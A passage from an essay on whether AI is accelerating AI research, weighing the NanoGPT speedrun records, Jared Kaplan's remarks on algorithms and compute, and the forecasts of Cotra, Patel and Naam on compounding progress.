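Jaffe and Sherburn found that models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Another year at that rate would make a model about 37 times as efficient as the best experts. The arithmetic that Brooks applied to programming tools shows that this is possible only if at least 97% of the compute in the experts' best attempts was avoidable. Even a perfect judge of ideas would need to run some experiments, and nobody knows how many.

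### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of performance as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records on the contest's small track and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. Record attempts all use the same hardware, so the gain came from better software.

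A METR researcher classified the records by how original they were. Fairly routine changes, such as adopting a new library or adjusting a setting, accounted for about a 21-fold speed-up, and deeper ideas contributed the remaining factor of about 1.5. This is encouraging for automation because much of the progress came from work that needs persistence more than brilliance. But many of the early records borrowed techniques from elsewhere, and a company at the frontier has fewer techniques to borrow.

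By April 2026, four records were credited to an AI agent alongside a human. None of them introduced a deep idea, but many recent records set by people alone didn't either. One agent discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. These records predate the models in METR's assessment, and four are too few to show whether AI's ideas were shallower than people's.

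The contest does suggest that small experiments can produce ideas that work at scale. Its contributors invented Muon, a method for adjusting a network during training, and Chinese developers later used it for the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. One example can't show how often this happens, and other tricks from the contest may work only on small models.

The speedrun fixes the hardware for the final run but not the compute that contestants spend looking for improvements. The records also leave out failed attempts, and the developers of the AI agents did not disclose how much compute they used. So we cannot use the 31-fold gain to estimate what extra labor would achieve with a fixed research budget. The gain does show how better algorithms reduce the compute an experiment needs when the target stays the same, since a full training run now takes under two minutes instead of 45.

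### Kaplan on algorithms and compute

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

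A common explanation for the jump in Anthropic's scores is extra compute. The analysis of Mythos suggested that the model might have used more compute than the trend, in which case progress could slow again once compute returned to the trend. Kaplan's account and METR's conclusion are both evidence against this explanation for the past year as a whole, but both rest on data that outsiders cannot see.

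Kaplan nevertheless called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because a company can train modest models while using a lot of compute to discover how to train them. If Anthropic's total compute grew faster than its largest training runs, the company could also run more near-frontier experiments. Its acceleration would then be weaker evidence of what labor can do when those experiments are scarce.

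### Cotra, Patel and Naam

Cotra expects the acceleration to compound, with more capable models further speeding up researchers, who would then build still more capable models. By Cotra's "naive extrapolation", this leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra compares today's gain to a researcher experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same gain by hiring any number of people.

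METR's assessment partly supports this view. Lorica writes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The size of the speed-up also surprised some forecasters. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. But the public cannot examine METR's analysis of bottlenecks, and some that have no effect at twice the old pace could still prevent research from reaching five times that pace.

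If σ is 0.69 and the inputs have equal weights, for example, unlimited labor could make algorithms improve at most about 4.8 times as fast as they did without AI. That is less than twice the 2.5x assumed for today, so the acceleration would soon stop unless compute grew faster. If σ is 1 or more, there is no such limit.

Patel, who also expects a year of enormous progress, compares the coming change with what AI has already done to mathematics. The comparison supports the idea that AI can supply abundant, capable research labor. It is less informative about compute, because human and AI mathematicians can find a proof by thinking and check it with modest computing.

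Naam, who doubts that progress will run away, estimated that the feedback loop was five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, it is too weak by less than a factor of two.

A doubled pace does not refute Naam. AI could have raised the rate of progress once, as time-sharing did for debugging, without making it rise indefinitely. If the gain in researchers' productivity stayed at 12x, progress would gradually slow as ideas became harder to find, unless compute or staff grew faster than before. Cotra's forecast requires that gain to keep growing fast enough to outweigh both the scarcity of experiments and the declining supply of easy ideas.
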